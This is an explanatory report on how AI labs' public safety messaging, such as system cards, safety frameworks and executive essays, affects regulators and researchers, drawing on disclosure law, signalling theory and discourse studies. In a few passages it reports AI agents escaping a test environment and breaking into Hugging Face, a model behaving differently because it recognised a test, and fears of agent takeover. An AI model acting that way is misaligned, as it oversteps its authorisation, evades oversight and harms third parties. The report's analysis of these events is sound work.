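# How AI labs' public messaging affects what regulators and researchers believe about safety

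## What AI labs publish about safety and who reads it

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. They publish a great deal about how safe their models are, what might go wrong with them and what they plan to do about it. Legislators, regulators and outside researchers read this material because they cannot observe most of what it describes. Research on its effects covers both warnings and reassurances, and draws on political science, media studies, law and the history of earlier technologies.

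### The documents

The material comes in seven common kinds, and most of it is voluntary.

| Material | Who makes it | Main audience | Does a law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Research and communications staff | Customers, journalists, other researchers | No |
| Executive essay | A chief executive or other leader, writing under their own name | Officials, journalists, investors, employees | No |
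| System card | Safety and testing staff | Researchers, business customers, officials | California requires much of the information and accepts a system card as the place for it |
| Safety framework | Safety, policy and legal staff | Officials, outside researchers, the lab's own employees | Yes, for the largest developers in California; New York and Illinois have passed similar laws |
| Keynote demonstration | Executives and product staff, on stage | Customers, software developers, the press | No |
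| Promotional film | Marketing staff and agencies | The general public | No |
| Testimony | Executives and policy staff | Members of a legislative committee | Usually not, though a legislature can summon a witness |

A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, described these documents while they were still voluntary. A typical card covered a model's intended uses, test scores, data and some caveats, but the detail varied a lot. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a single collection of web text, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA observed that this unevenness makes it hard for a reader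 to tell whether a company hid information or did not have it.

The organisations that answered NTIA's consultation had different readers in mind for the cards. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face had prospective users in mind, and the Association for Computing Machinery had experts. Mozilla thought the cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something for the "average person". Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation schemes and 22 empirical studies and concluded that no single document can serve all these groups equally. The technical reports for GPT-4 and Llama 2 can run past 50 dense pages, which suits an AI researcher, but an official without technical staff probably reads about the same findings in a blog post or a news story.

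A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Britain encouraged labs to publish such policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). By November 2025, published frameworks included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and equivalents from Meta and xAI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

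California then wrote both practices into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text. The law's heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using over 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model above that computing threshold, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies still choose their own danger thresholds and tests.

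The American Enterprise Institute think tank's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. New York's requirements begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The Illinois law goes further by requiring yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported.

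### Why officials and researchers depend on them

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) reported the complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The EU's AI Office could not compel a lab to hand over documents or give access to a model until 2 August.

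The episode is an extreme case of a common problem. Labs hold their unreleased models, internal test results and incident records, and outsiders can see these only as far as a law or an agreement allows.

Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of unreleased models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The US federal government tests some models before release, but only if the company agrees. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, reports that a June executive order set up voluntary early access to models. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft,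 OpenAI and xAI.

Independent evaluation, meaning testing by a body the lab does not control, could in principle replace the lab's own account of its results. California and New York leave it optional. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a third-party requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York's legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that California has since adopted laws on standards for independent AI audits.

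Incident records are the hardest for outsiders to see. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours where someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers deaths and injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A break-in that hurts nobody may well fall outside it. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so researchers will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

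Under the EU's code of practice, officials also get more information about AI models than the public does. Labs can sign the code as a way to comply with the AI Act. The text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, asks each signatory to give the AI Office a full report on a model by the time it goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

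Researchers now rely more than regulators on what AI labs say publicly about safety. Regulators in California and Brussels have a private channel to the labs, while researchers outside government have only the published version and whatever tests a released model allows. Winecoff and Bogen point out that published documents do not always reflect the details a company has recorded internally.

Private access gives regulators only a limited advantage, because the labs also produce the information they share privately, and someone has to check it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment, and it hired its technical experts from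 places like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says officials face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 responds by trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage and disclose risks, and by having government bodies verify what they disclose. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, which shows how small the pool of expertise is.

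### Frames, agendas, capture and hype

Arguments about the labs' influence lean on four terms, which people often use loosely.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects and so suggests what the problem is and who should solve it. For instance, a lab that describes AI development as a race with China suggests that the danger is delay and that national security officials should take charge.

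Agenda-setting is influence over which issues get attention, rather than over what people conclude about them. For example, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House then began to discuss government review of models before release, though the resulting order made such review voluntary, according to CSIS.

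Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Governor JB Pritzker accused many in Washington of this when he signed the Illinois law, describing them as "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The industry's approval of a rule is not enough to support an accusation of capture, since the same rule can suit both a company and the public.

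Hype is a claim about a technology, hopeful or alarming, that goes beyond the evidence. A lab would be engaging in hype if it promised a cure for cancer based on one good benchmark score or predicted catastrophe based on one staged test.

### What a claim of influence has to establish

The claim that a lab's message influenced policy or research combines four smaller claims: the lab published the message, it reached a particular official or researcher, it changed what that person believed, and the new belief changed a policy or a research plan. If any of these is false, the larger claim is false too. For example, a minister who already favoured light regulation may quote a lab's essay in a speech because it is convenient, even though the essay didn't change the minister's beliefs.

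Researchers use different methods to study what labs publish, who notices it, and how it affects beliefs and decisions. Close reading and word counts show what a lab published and what it stressed, but not who noticed it. Hearing transcripts, footnotes in government reports and news coverage are evidence of reach. Effects on belief are harder to measure. The best test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to read one message or another, and a survey before and after an announcement is a weaker substitute. To study effects on decisions, researchers compare successive drafts of a bill, interview the people who wrote it, or look at what funders and scientists took up next.

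*Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), a dissertation on the early years of US AI policy, combined several of these methods. It used document analysis of federal policy texts, time series of what policymakers, the media and the public were discussing, and a field experiment that recorded how state legislators engaged with material about AI. Time series can show whose attention shifted first, but not whether one group influenced another, because both may be reacting to the same product launch at different speeds. Random assignment in the field experiment avoids this problem, but a legislator's engagement with a message doesn't show how they will vote.

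While the state bills were under discussion, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework that, according to CSIS, it explicitly intended to inform legislators. SB 53 resembles the proposal in that both focus on the largest developers and require them to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Anthropic certainly published the proposal, and it probably reached legislators, but the resemblance doesn't prove that it influenced the bill.

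But the similarity could have other explanations. Britain had asked for published safety policies in 2023, and 20 companies had signed similar commitments at Seoul in 2024, so the lab and the legislators were drawing on the same ideas. Anthropic may also have proposed rules it already expected. And SB 53 covers the security of model weights, the numerical parameters needed to copy a model, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's proposal. CSIS calls the general pattern a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies, which seems fair and is a weaker claim than one of influence.

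### Influence, accuracy and intent

Whether a message changed a belief, whether it was true, and what its author intended are three separate questions. People who argue about the labs tend to treat an answer to one as an answer to another. For example, a critic may take the fact that a company profits from a claim as proof that the claim is false, and a defender may take the claim's sincerity as proof that it did no harm.

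Readers cannot infer whether a safety claim is accurate from the lab's sincerity or from what it gains by making the claim. A lab may truthfully report that its model can find security flaws, prompt a government to act, and gain customers from the publicity. Another lab may report in good faith that its model almost never misbehaves, but mislead readers because the model recognised that it was being tested. Outside checks can measure the accuracy of system cards, which does not depend on whether officials read them.

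California's statute forbids developers of models above the computing threshold to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. The ban is not confined to the documents that the law requires, so on its face it covers an essay or a promotional film as much as a system card. A statement can break the law even if nobody believed it. The statute exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a lab can be wrong about catastrophic risk without breaking the law.

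All of this applies to warnings as well as to cheerful messages. The labs' messages of 2025 and 2026 mix promise with warning, often in the same document. A safety framework, for example, lists ways a model could help kill people and then explains why the company can be trusted to build it. The news about Mythos was both a warning to governments and an impressive account of what Anthropic's product could do, which is one reason critics dismiss such warnings as marketing. The labs were already raising alarm in 2023, when OpenAI openly asked governments to license the most powerful models.

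## Theory of when to believe a speaker with a stake in the answer

A regulator who reads that a new AI model is "low risk" knows that the lab has information the regulator lacks and wants a particular response. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s as a game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who has to act on the sender's message. How much the receiver should believe depends on what the sender wants, what the sender gives up by sending the message, whether anyone can check it, and whether the sender fixed its method of reporting before it knew the result. In the examples below, the regulator only decides whether to grant approval, but this decision can represent any choice a lab cares about, such as whether to open an investigation.

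### How far a statement should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a message should change a belief. It is simplest in odds, where a 90% chance is 9 to 1:

odds of "safe" after the message = odds of "safe" before it × (chance of the message if safe ÷ chance of the message if unsafe)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines news as more favourable when this ratio is higher.

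Suppose, as a made-up example, that a regulator starts out 90% sure that a model is safe and then hears from either the lab or an independent evaluator.

| Speaker | Chance of saying "low risk" if the model is safe | Chance of saying "low risk" if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio of "low risk" | Belief in safety after "low risk" | Belief in safety after "high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 93% | 53% |
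| Independent evaluator | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 99% | 33% |

The lab's reassurance raises the odds that the model is safe from 9:1 to about 14:1, which lowers the chance that it is unsafe from 10% to 6.6%. The evaluator's reassurance raises the odds to about 86:1 and lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to 1.2%.

Both speakers are equally accurate about safe models, so they differ only in what they would say about an unsafe one. A lab that has called ten safe models safe has therefore shown little about its credibility. The lab's bad news is also far more informative than its good news. The lab rarely says "high risk", and when it does, the regulator's belief that the model is safe drops from 90% to 53%.

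### Cheap talk

The lab's 60% needs explaining. If it wants approval whatever the truth, why would it ever admit that a model is unsafe?

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that does not suit her, she tells the employer the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, her claim to high ability is uninformative because she would make it either way. Similarly, a lab that always wants approval says "low risk" of every model, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the regulator's belief stays at 90%. For the 60% to make sense, something else must hold the lab back, such as scruples, fear of exposure or the law.

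Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes, since a lab that expects a disaster to ruin it shares some of the regulator's concern. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests partly agree. They proved that the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the messages can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired an error in the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

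In a version of the game in *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, a model's safety runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The regulator wants to set its permissiveness equal to the model's safety, while the lab wants it 0.1 higher. An exact report cannot be credible, because if the regulator believed it, the lab would overstate safety by 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from the report wouldn't solve the problem, because the lab would then overstate safety by 0.2.

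But the regulator can believe two vague messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". It responds to each with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose the lab has a bias of 0.1, so that when its model has a safety of 0.25 it would like permissiveness of 0.35. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is, the lab does better by truthfully saying "below 0.3" than by exaggerating. With a bias of 0.05, the lab could credibly distinguish three ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, no message would carry any information. On this account, a lab's vague statement about risk may be the most precise one a regulator has reason to believe, rather than an evasion.

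Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that a speaker who always wants the same answer cannot be believed about one quantity but can often be believed when comparing two. In Wolitzky's illustration, a seller with two products tells a buyer which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A lab that always wants approval might likewise be believable about which of two models is safer, provided it doesn't care which one the regulator approves. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, since even a slight preference between the two could determine what the speaker says.

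The same reasoning applies to warnings. A regulator can believe a lab's warning that it is dangerous if the lab would want to be thought dangerous only when that was true. If the lab would gain from a reputation for powerful products whether or not it was accurate, its warnings are no more credible than its reassurances.

### Signals that cost something

A speaker can be more credible than words alone allow by taking an action that would be too burdensome for a speaker with something to hide. Spence (1973) developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling*, using the example of an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are.

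In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and productive ones are worth 2. Education teaches them nothing useful, but *y* units of it cost less productive workers *y* and productive workers only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education raises a worker's pay by 1, so it is worthwhile for less productive workers only if *y\** is below 1, and for productive workers if *y\** is below 2. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

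This result depends on education costing the two groups different amounts. If it cost both the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Lavish spending on a safety campaign is uninformative for the same reason, since the campaign costs a careless lab as much as a careful one. A promise to pay for damage, however, costs more on average for a lab with an unsafe model. Suppose a lab offers to pay $1 billion if its model causes a certain kind of disaster, and the chance of that is 1% for a safe model and 20% for an unsafe one. The promise costs an average of $10 million for the safe model and $200 million for the unsafe one. If approval is worth $100 million, only a lab that believes its model is safe will make the offer (assuming it could actually pay).

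Withholding a finished model may also be a costly signal, if a lab that did not believe its own warning would lose more by withholding the model than a lab that did.

Spence's example is also a warning to regulators who like to see companies make sacrifices. An employer who raises the bar from 1.2 to 1.8 learns nothing new and leaves productive workers worse off. The bar is partly a convention, because any value in the range confirms the employer's beliefs once applicants respond to it.

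### Disclosure and the meaning of silence

Claims from a speaker with a stake in the answer are more credible when the receiver can check them. Milgrom studied what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party selectively provides data to a decision-maker, and gave a regulated firm and its regulator as an example. The sender may omit facts but may not misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose a lie or the law forbids lying.

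Suppose every lab must run the same test, graded from A to D, but may keep its grade secret. Labs with an A publish it. Readers then know that a silent lab got a B or worse, so labs with a B publish to avoid being confused with the Cs and Ds. Labs with a C then publish for the same reason. Only labs with a D stay silent, and readers can infer their grade. Milgrom proved the general result that the receiver assumes anything the sender withholds is very unfavourable, and that the sender's best response to such "extreme skepticism" is to disclose everything relevant.

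This requires the receiver to know what there is to disclose. In Milgrom's basic game, the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying a seller who holds an unknown amount of evidence but did not analyze that case.

A lab's silence is much weaker evidence of a failed test when readers don't know whether the lab ran it. Suppose 10% of models would fail a certain test, and labs publish passes and hide failures. If readers know that every lab ran the test, they can be certain that a silent lab's model failed. Now suppose that only half of labs, chosen at random, ran the test, and nobody outside knows which. Of 100 labs, 50 are silent because they have no result and 5 because they are hiding a failure. Five of the 50 untested models would also have failed, so 10 of the 55 silent labs have a bad model. The chance that a silent lab's model is bad is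 therefore 18%, compared with the 10% that readers assumed at the start and 100% when every lab ran the test.

NTIA complained of this problem in system cards, where a reader cannot tell whether a company hid information or never had it. A law could make a lab's silence informative by setting a list of required tests, or by requiring labs to say which tests they ran. SB 53 does less, since companies still choose their own tests.

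A speaker may also stay silent for innocent reasons. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, parties weigh the burden of reporting a fact against its effect on the decision, and they typically don't reveal everything. For example, a small lab may leave out a dull result because writing it up would take a week.

A different problem arises when a buyer can take in only some of the seller's evidence. Milgrom showed that the seller can then report just the most favourable items. An official who can read only five of a lab's fifty results should expect to see the best five, and should infer that the other forty-five are no better than the worst of those five. An official who reasons this way is not deceived, but still learns much less than the lab knows.

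### Choosing which test to run

A lab can also influence a regulator by how it designs a test, even if it reports every result truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant but must tell the judge the full outcome.

Suppose the regulator thinks that 30% of models like this one are safe, and approves a model if the chance that it is safe is at least 50%. Without a test it always refuses, and with a perfect test it approves 30% of the time. The lab's best choice is a test that every safe model passes and that three in seven unsafe models also pass.

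Out of 100 models, 30 are safe and all of them pass the test, but so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The regulator knows that half of the 60 models that pass are safe, which is just enough for approval. The lab therefore wins approval 60% of the time, even though the regulator knows that 70% of the models are unsafe, how the test works and why the lab chose it.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which requires only that the regulator's possible beliefs average out to its starting belief. Here the regulator ends up at 50% six times in ten and at zero four times in ten, which averages to 30%. The lab has arranged for all the bad news to come from failures, where it does the lab no further harm because the regulator would have refused anyway.

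The regulator gains nothing from the test. It would have been right 70 times in 100 if it had refused every model without testing. When it follows the test, it approves 30 safe models and refuses 40 unsafe ones, which is also 70 correct decisions.

A stricter standard would help. If the regulator required 75% confidence that a model is safe, the test that best serves the lab would pass only one unsafe model in seven, and the approval rate would fall to 40%. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver able to commit to refusing whenever any doubt remained could force the sender to reveal everything. Even a little independent evidence is valuable, because the lab's test leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and refusing.

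The incentive reverses when the regulator is already convinced. If the regulator is 90% confident that the system is safe, as in the earlier example, and its standard is 50%, it approves by default. A test could then only hurt the lab, so in this game trusted companies have no reason to look for evidence of danger.

The argument assumes that the lab commits to its test before seeing the result. Medical journals get close to this by requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. A lab that can privately rerun a test, or change it after a bad score, has made no such commitment, and Wolitzky says the assumption is often inappropriate. But Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that commitment never hurts the sender, so a lab in this example could win approval from a rational regulator at most 60% of the time, however it communicated.

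It also matters whether the listener faces a yes-or-no decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician choosing from a continuous range of policies. With the preferences they assumed, the lobbyist generally did best with either a fully revealing study or none. They noted that industry-funded studies nonetheless often seem to favour the industry, and suggested that the intended audience may not be fully rational or that lobbyists may distort the results afterwards.

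### Real officials and real companies

These results describe what a careful reasoner would do, and real officials may not reason that way. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than game theory predicts and question each other less. They cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk freely did better than the theoretical maximum, apparently because some told the truth when lying would have benefited them. A trusting official may do well with an honest lab and badly with a dishonest one. The games alone can't show which kind of lab or official is more common.

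Labs also differ from the speakers in the simplest games because they expect to be heard again. Spence wrote about job applicants, who are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The few leading AI labs address the same officials year after year, so being caught lying could hurt them considerably. That risk restrains them less when nobody will be able to check a claim for years.

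Legal duties have a similar effect. California's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives a lab a reason not to call a model "low risk" when it knows the model is dangerous. Economists have studied cases like this, which fall between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. In Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, for instance, a sender can lie but faces a penalty for doing so. The size of that penalty for an AI lab is unknown, and so is the real figure that the invented 60% stands in for.

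Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that sender and receiver hold the same belief before any message arrives. That assumption is hard to apply to AI companies, because their earlier essays, films and demonstrations may already have strongly influenced what an official believes about AI before opening a system card.

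## Studies of the wording of lab documents

Researchers have begun to study the wording of the labs' web pages and their executives' essays. They often use critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading to find what a text assumes, stresses and leaves out, and whose power its wording supports.

### Seventy-five documents from three labs

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe safety to the public. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words (harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility) and collected 25 documents per company. The full set, completed by July 2025, contained 38 updates such as blog posts, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed a list of labels, such as "enforcement limitations", by testing it on small batches of documents.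 One of them then labelled the whole set.

They reported six findings. The first three concern what the companies discuss and the rest concern how they discuss it.

| Subject | Finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Companies, users and governments all share it, but who answers for actual harm is unclear | Google puts companies and developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors" but also wants guidance from governments |
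| Governance | Companies point to their own committees and policies, and ask for narrow regulation | Anthropic wants rules to be "as surgical as possible" |
| Risk | Companies list dangers from bias to bioweapons and describe a continuous cycle of testing and fixing | Anthropic searches for patterns of misuse across many conversations |
| Authority | Companies present themselves as indispensable experts | OpenAI argues that it must build the most advanced AI to have a say in its effects |
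| Change and scale | Safety is never finished and concerns the whole world | OpenAI releases systems gradually and learns from their use |
| Comparisons | Companies liken AI to other high-risk technologies | Anthropic cites radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and flight tests of new aircraft |

The finding that matters most to a regulator is that the companies wrote a lot about responsibility and little about accountability. De and colleagues define responsibility as a duty to prevent future harm, and accountability as an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened.

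The labs would probably reply that they are just describing the facts. A user who asks a chatbot to help with a scam does share the blame, and only governments can pass laws. No company can foresee everything a hundred million people will do with a product, and OpenAI wrote in one of the documents that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise attributes the size of AI's risks to the choices of both the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

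This reply is mostly right, but it doesn't address the complaint. Everyone can have a part in safety even if nobody has agreed to pay for the damage. Labs do learn from releasing models gradually, but that doesn't settle what they owe people who get hurt while the labs are learning.

The complaint is weaker in Google's case, because Google did address who should pay. It advised governments to rely on existing contract and tort law until thorough research showed that those laws had failed. That position suits Google, but it isn't vague. Many of the study's Google quotations, including this one, come from a single document, so its account of Google depends heavily on that document.

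De and colleagues treat the "surgical" quotation as resistance to regulation and paraphrase it as a warning against burdening companies. But Anthropic objected to "burdens that are unnecessary or unrelated to the issues at hand", and the same document urged governments to act promptly. A reader's trust in Anthropic will determine whether they see the quotation as advice on drafting a good law or as a bid for a weak one. The bills Anthropic later supported or opposed are better evidence of which reading is right.

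The comparisons with nuclear power and aviation can also be read in more than one way. De and colleagues think the comparisons strengthen the companies' authority by suggesting that AI is dangerous but that experts can manage it. But outside regulators license nuclear plants and can ground aircraft, so an official who took the comparisons seriously might conclude that AI labs need outside regulation too.

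### OpenAI's vocabulary over ten years

Counting words involves less judgement than labelling passages. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted terms in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted variants such as "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one term.

| Term | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
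|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics, ethical | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Wilfley and colleagues describe a fivefold rise in the use of safety terms in 2023 and 2024, but their yearly counts rise more steeply, to six times the 2022 level in 2023 and almost eleven times in 2024. These are raw counts, so part of the increase may reflect OpenAI publishing more after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. But that can't be the whole explanation, because mentions of "alignment" fell over the same period.

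Only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it only once. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them mentioned ethics in the text.

The researchers also checked 180 of OpenAI's papers and reports and found some form of the word in 17% of them, compared with 4% of the web articles. Two of the three papers that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. This comparison is the most informative part of the study because it shows one organisation using different vocabularies for different readers. An official who reads only the website will see AI presented as a matter of safety and risk, which suggests testing and engineering. They will see much less language that raises questions about fairness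 and who gets to decide.

Word counts can mislead when a word has several uses. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, but the researchers saw from the surrounding words that it was mostly used in its machine-learning sense, a rule by which a system chooses its actions. The counts can't establish their conclusion that OpenAI engaged in "ethics washing", or using ethical talk as cover for the lack of real constraints. OpenAI is also an odd example of this because it hardly mentions ethics. "Safety" may now serve the same purpose, but showing that would require comparing OpenAI's words with its conduct, which the researchers recommend as a next step.

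### Essays by executives and investors

Executives' essays are more personal than company websites and often bolder. For *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) began with 19 people who control the development or funding of AI and found 32 substantial texts by them. The final sample was 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by the seven people who had written most on the subject. Four of the seven were executives: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The others were the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

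The "doctrine" of the title is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences that expressed or opposed it, gave each label a weight of 1 or 2, and adjusted for the length of the text. With *P* as the total for the doctrine and *A* as the total against it, each text received two scores:

adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = the smaller of *P* and *A* ÷ (*P* + *A*)

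A text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Andreessen's two essays were strongly and one-sidedly in favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety framework were strongly against. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine between their first text and their second.

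That last result is weak evidence that Pichai changed his mind. His first text was a 2020 article on why Google thought AI needed regulation, and his second was about a 2025 summit he called a golden age of innovation. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the occasion and the audience.

The study's best-known finding is that in 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technological solution. The exception was Andreessen, who admitted no risks in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Pérez-Urbina calls the move from risk to technical fix "insidious" because repetition makes more technology seem like the natural answer to a harmful technology.

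The scoring builds in some of this suspicion. Admitting a risk adds 1 to *A*, and proposing a technical solution adds 2 to *P*. An executive who admits that a model leaks private data and proposes a software patch moves one point closer to techno-supremacy, even if the patch is the right response. Proposing a law instead would have added 2 to *A*. The pattern also appears in the texts that scored as most critical of technology, so finding it in an essay is weak evidence of the writer's general outlook.

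### Words with two meanings

Wording can also mislead even when every sentence is defensible. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that many AI terms have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. Speakers benefit from both, they argue, because the public hears the everyday meaning and the speaker can fall back on the technical one if challenged. They call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

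"Reasoning" is one of their examples. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" uses the word to mean producing intermediate text before an answer and, despite its title, leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning. "Alignment" is another example. It suggests harmony between a machine and human values, but it often refers to narrower methods, such as training a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

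LaCroix and colleagues argue that anyone who chooses a familiar word for a technical purpose can foresee how laypeople will take it, and is responsible for the result. They don't accuse speakers of meaning to deceive, which makes their argument easier to defend because nobody has to prove what a researcher was thinking. But the argument depends on a claim about how laypeople understand the words, and they offer no data from readers to support it.

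One way to test the argument is to replace a word with its technical meaning and see whether the sentence is just as convincing. Amodei's essays of late 2026 contain two uses of "alignment" that can be tested this way. In the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and warns that a more capable group with "a similar level of *misalignment*" could have caused a catastrophe. The warning is just as strong if "misalignment" is replaced with "tendency to do what the developer did not intend", because the agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

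The other use is a reassurance. In a passage that the forum user StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve "the quality of its alignment". Replacing that phrase with "its results on our training targets and behaviour tests" would make the sentence noticeably less reassuring to a reader who had pictured a model that shares human values.

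So the argument holds for the reassurance but not for the warning, and only particular uses of the word are at fault. The older vocabulary has problems too. LaCroix and colleagues note that programmers would once have called unintended behaviour a bug. But "bug" is too comforting a word for a trained model, because it suggests a faulty line of code that someone can find and correct, when the developers may not know why the model misbehaves.

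### Hope and alarm in one essay

Amodei's September essay shows how promises and warnings work together. He begins by saying that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then turns to the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes slowing the improvement of AI models without halting it.

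The alarming passages give a reason to slow down, while the hopeful ones give a reason not to stop. According to the hopeful passages, people die every year whom the technology could have saved. Together, the two kinds of passage support a middle course of building carefully, which is also how Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy.

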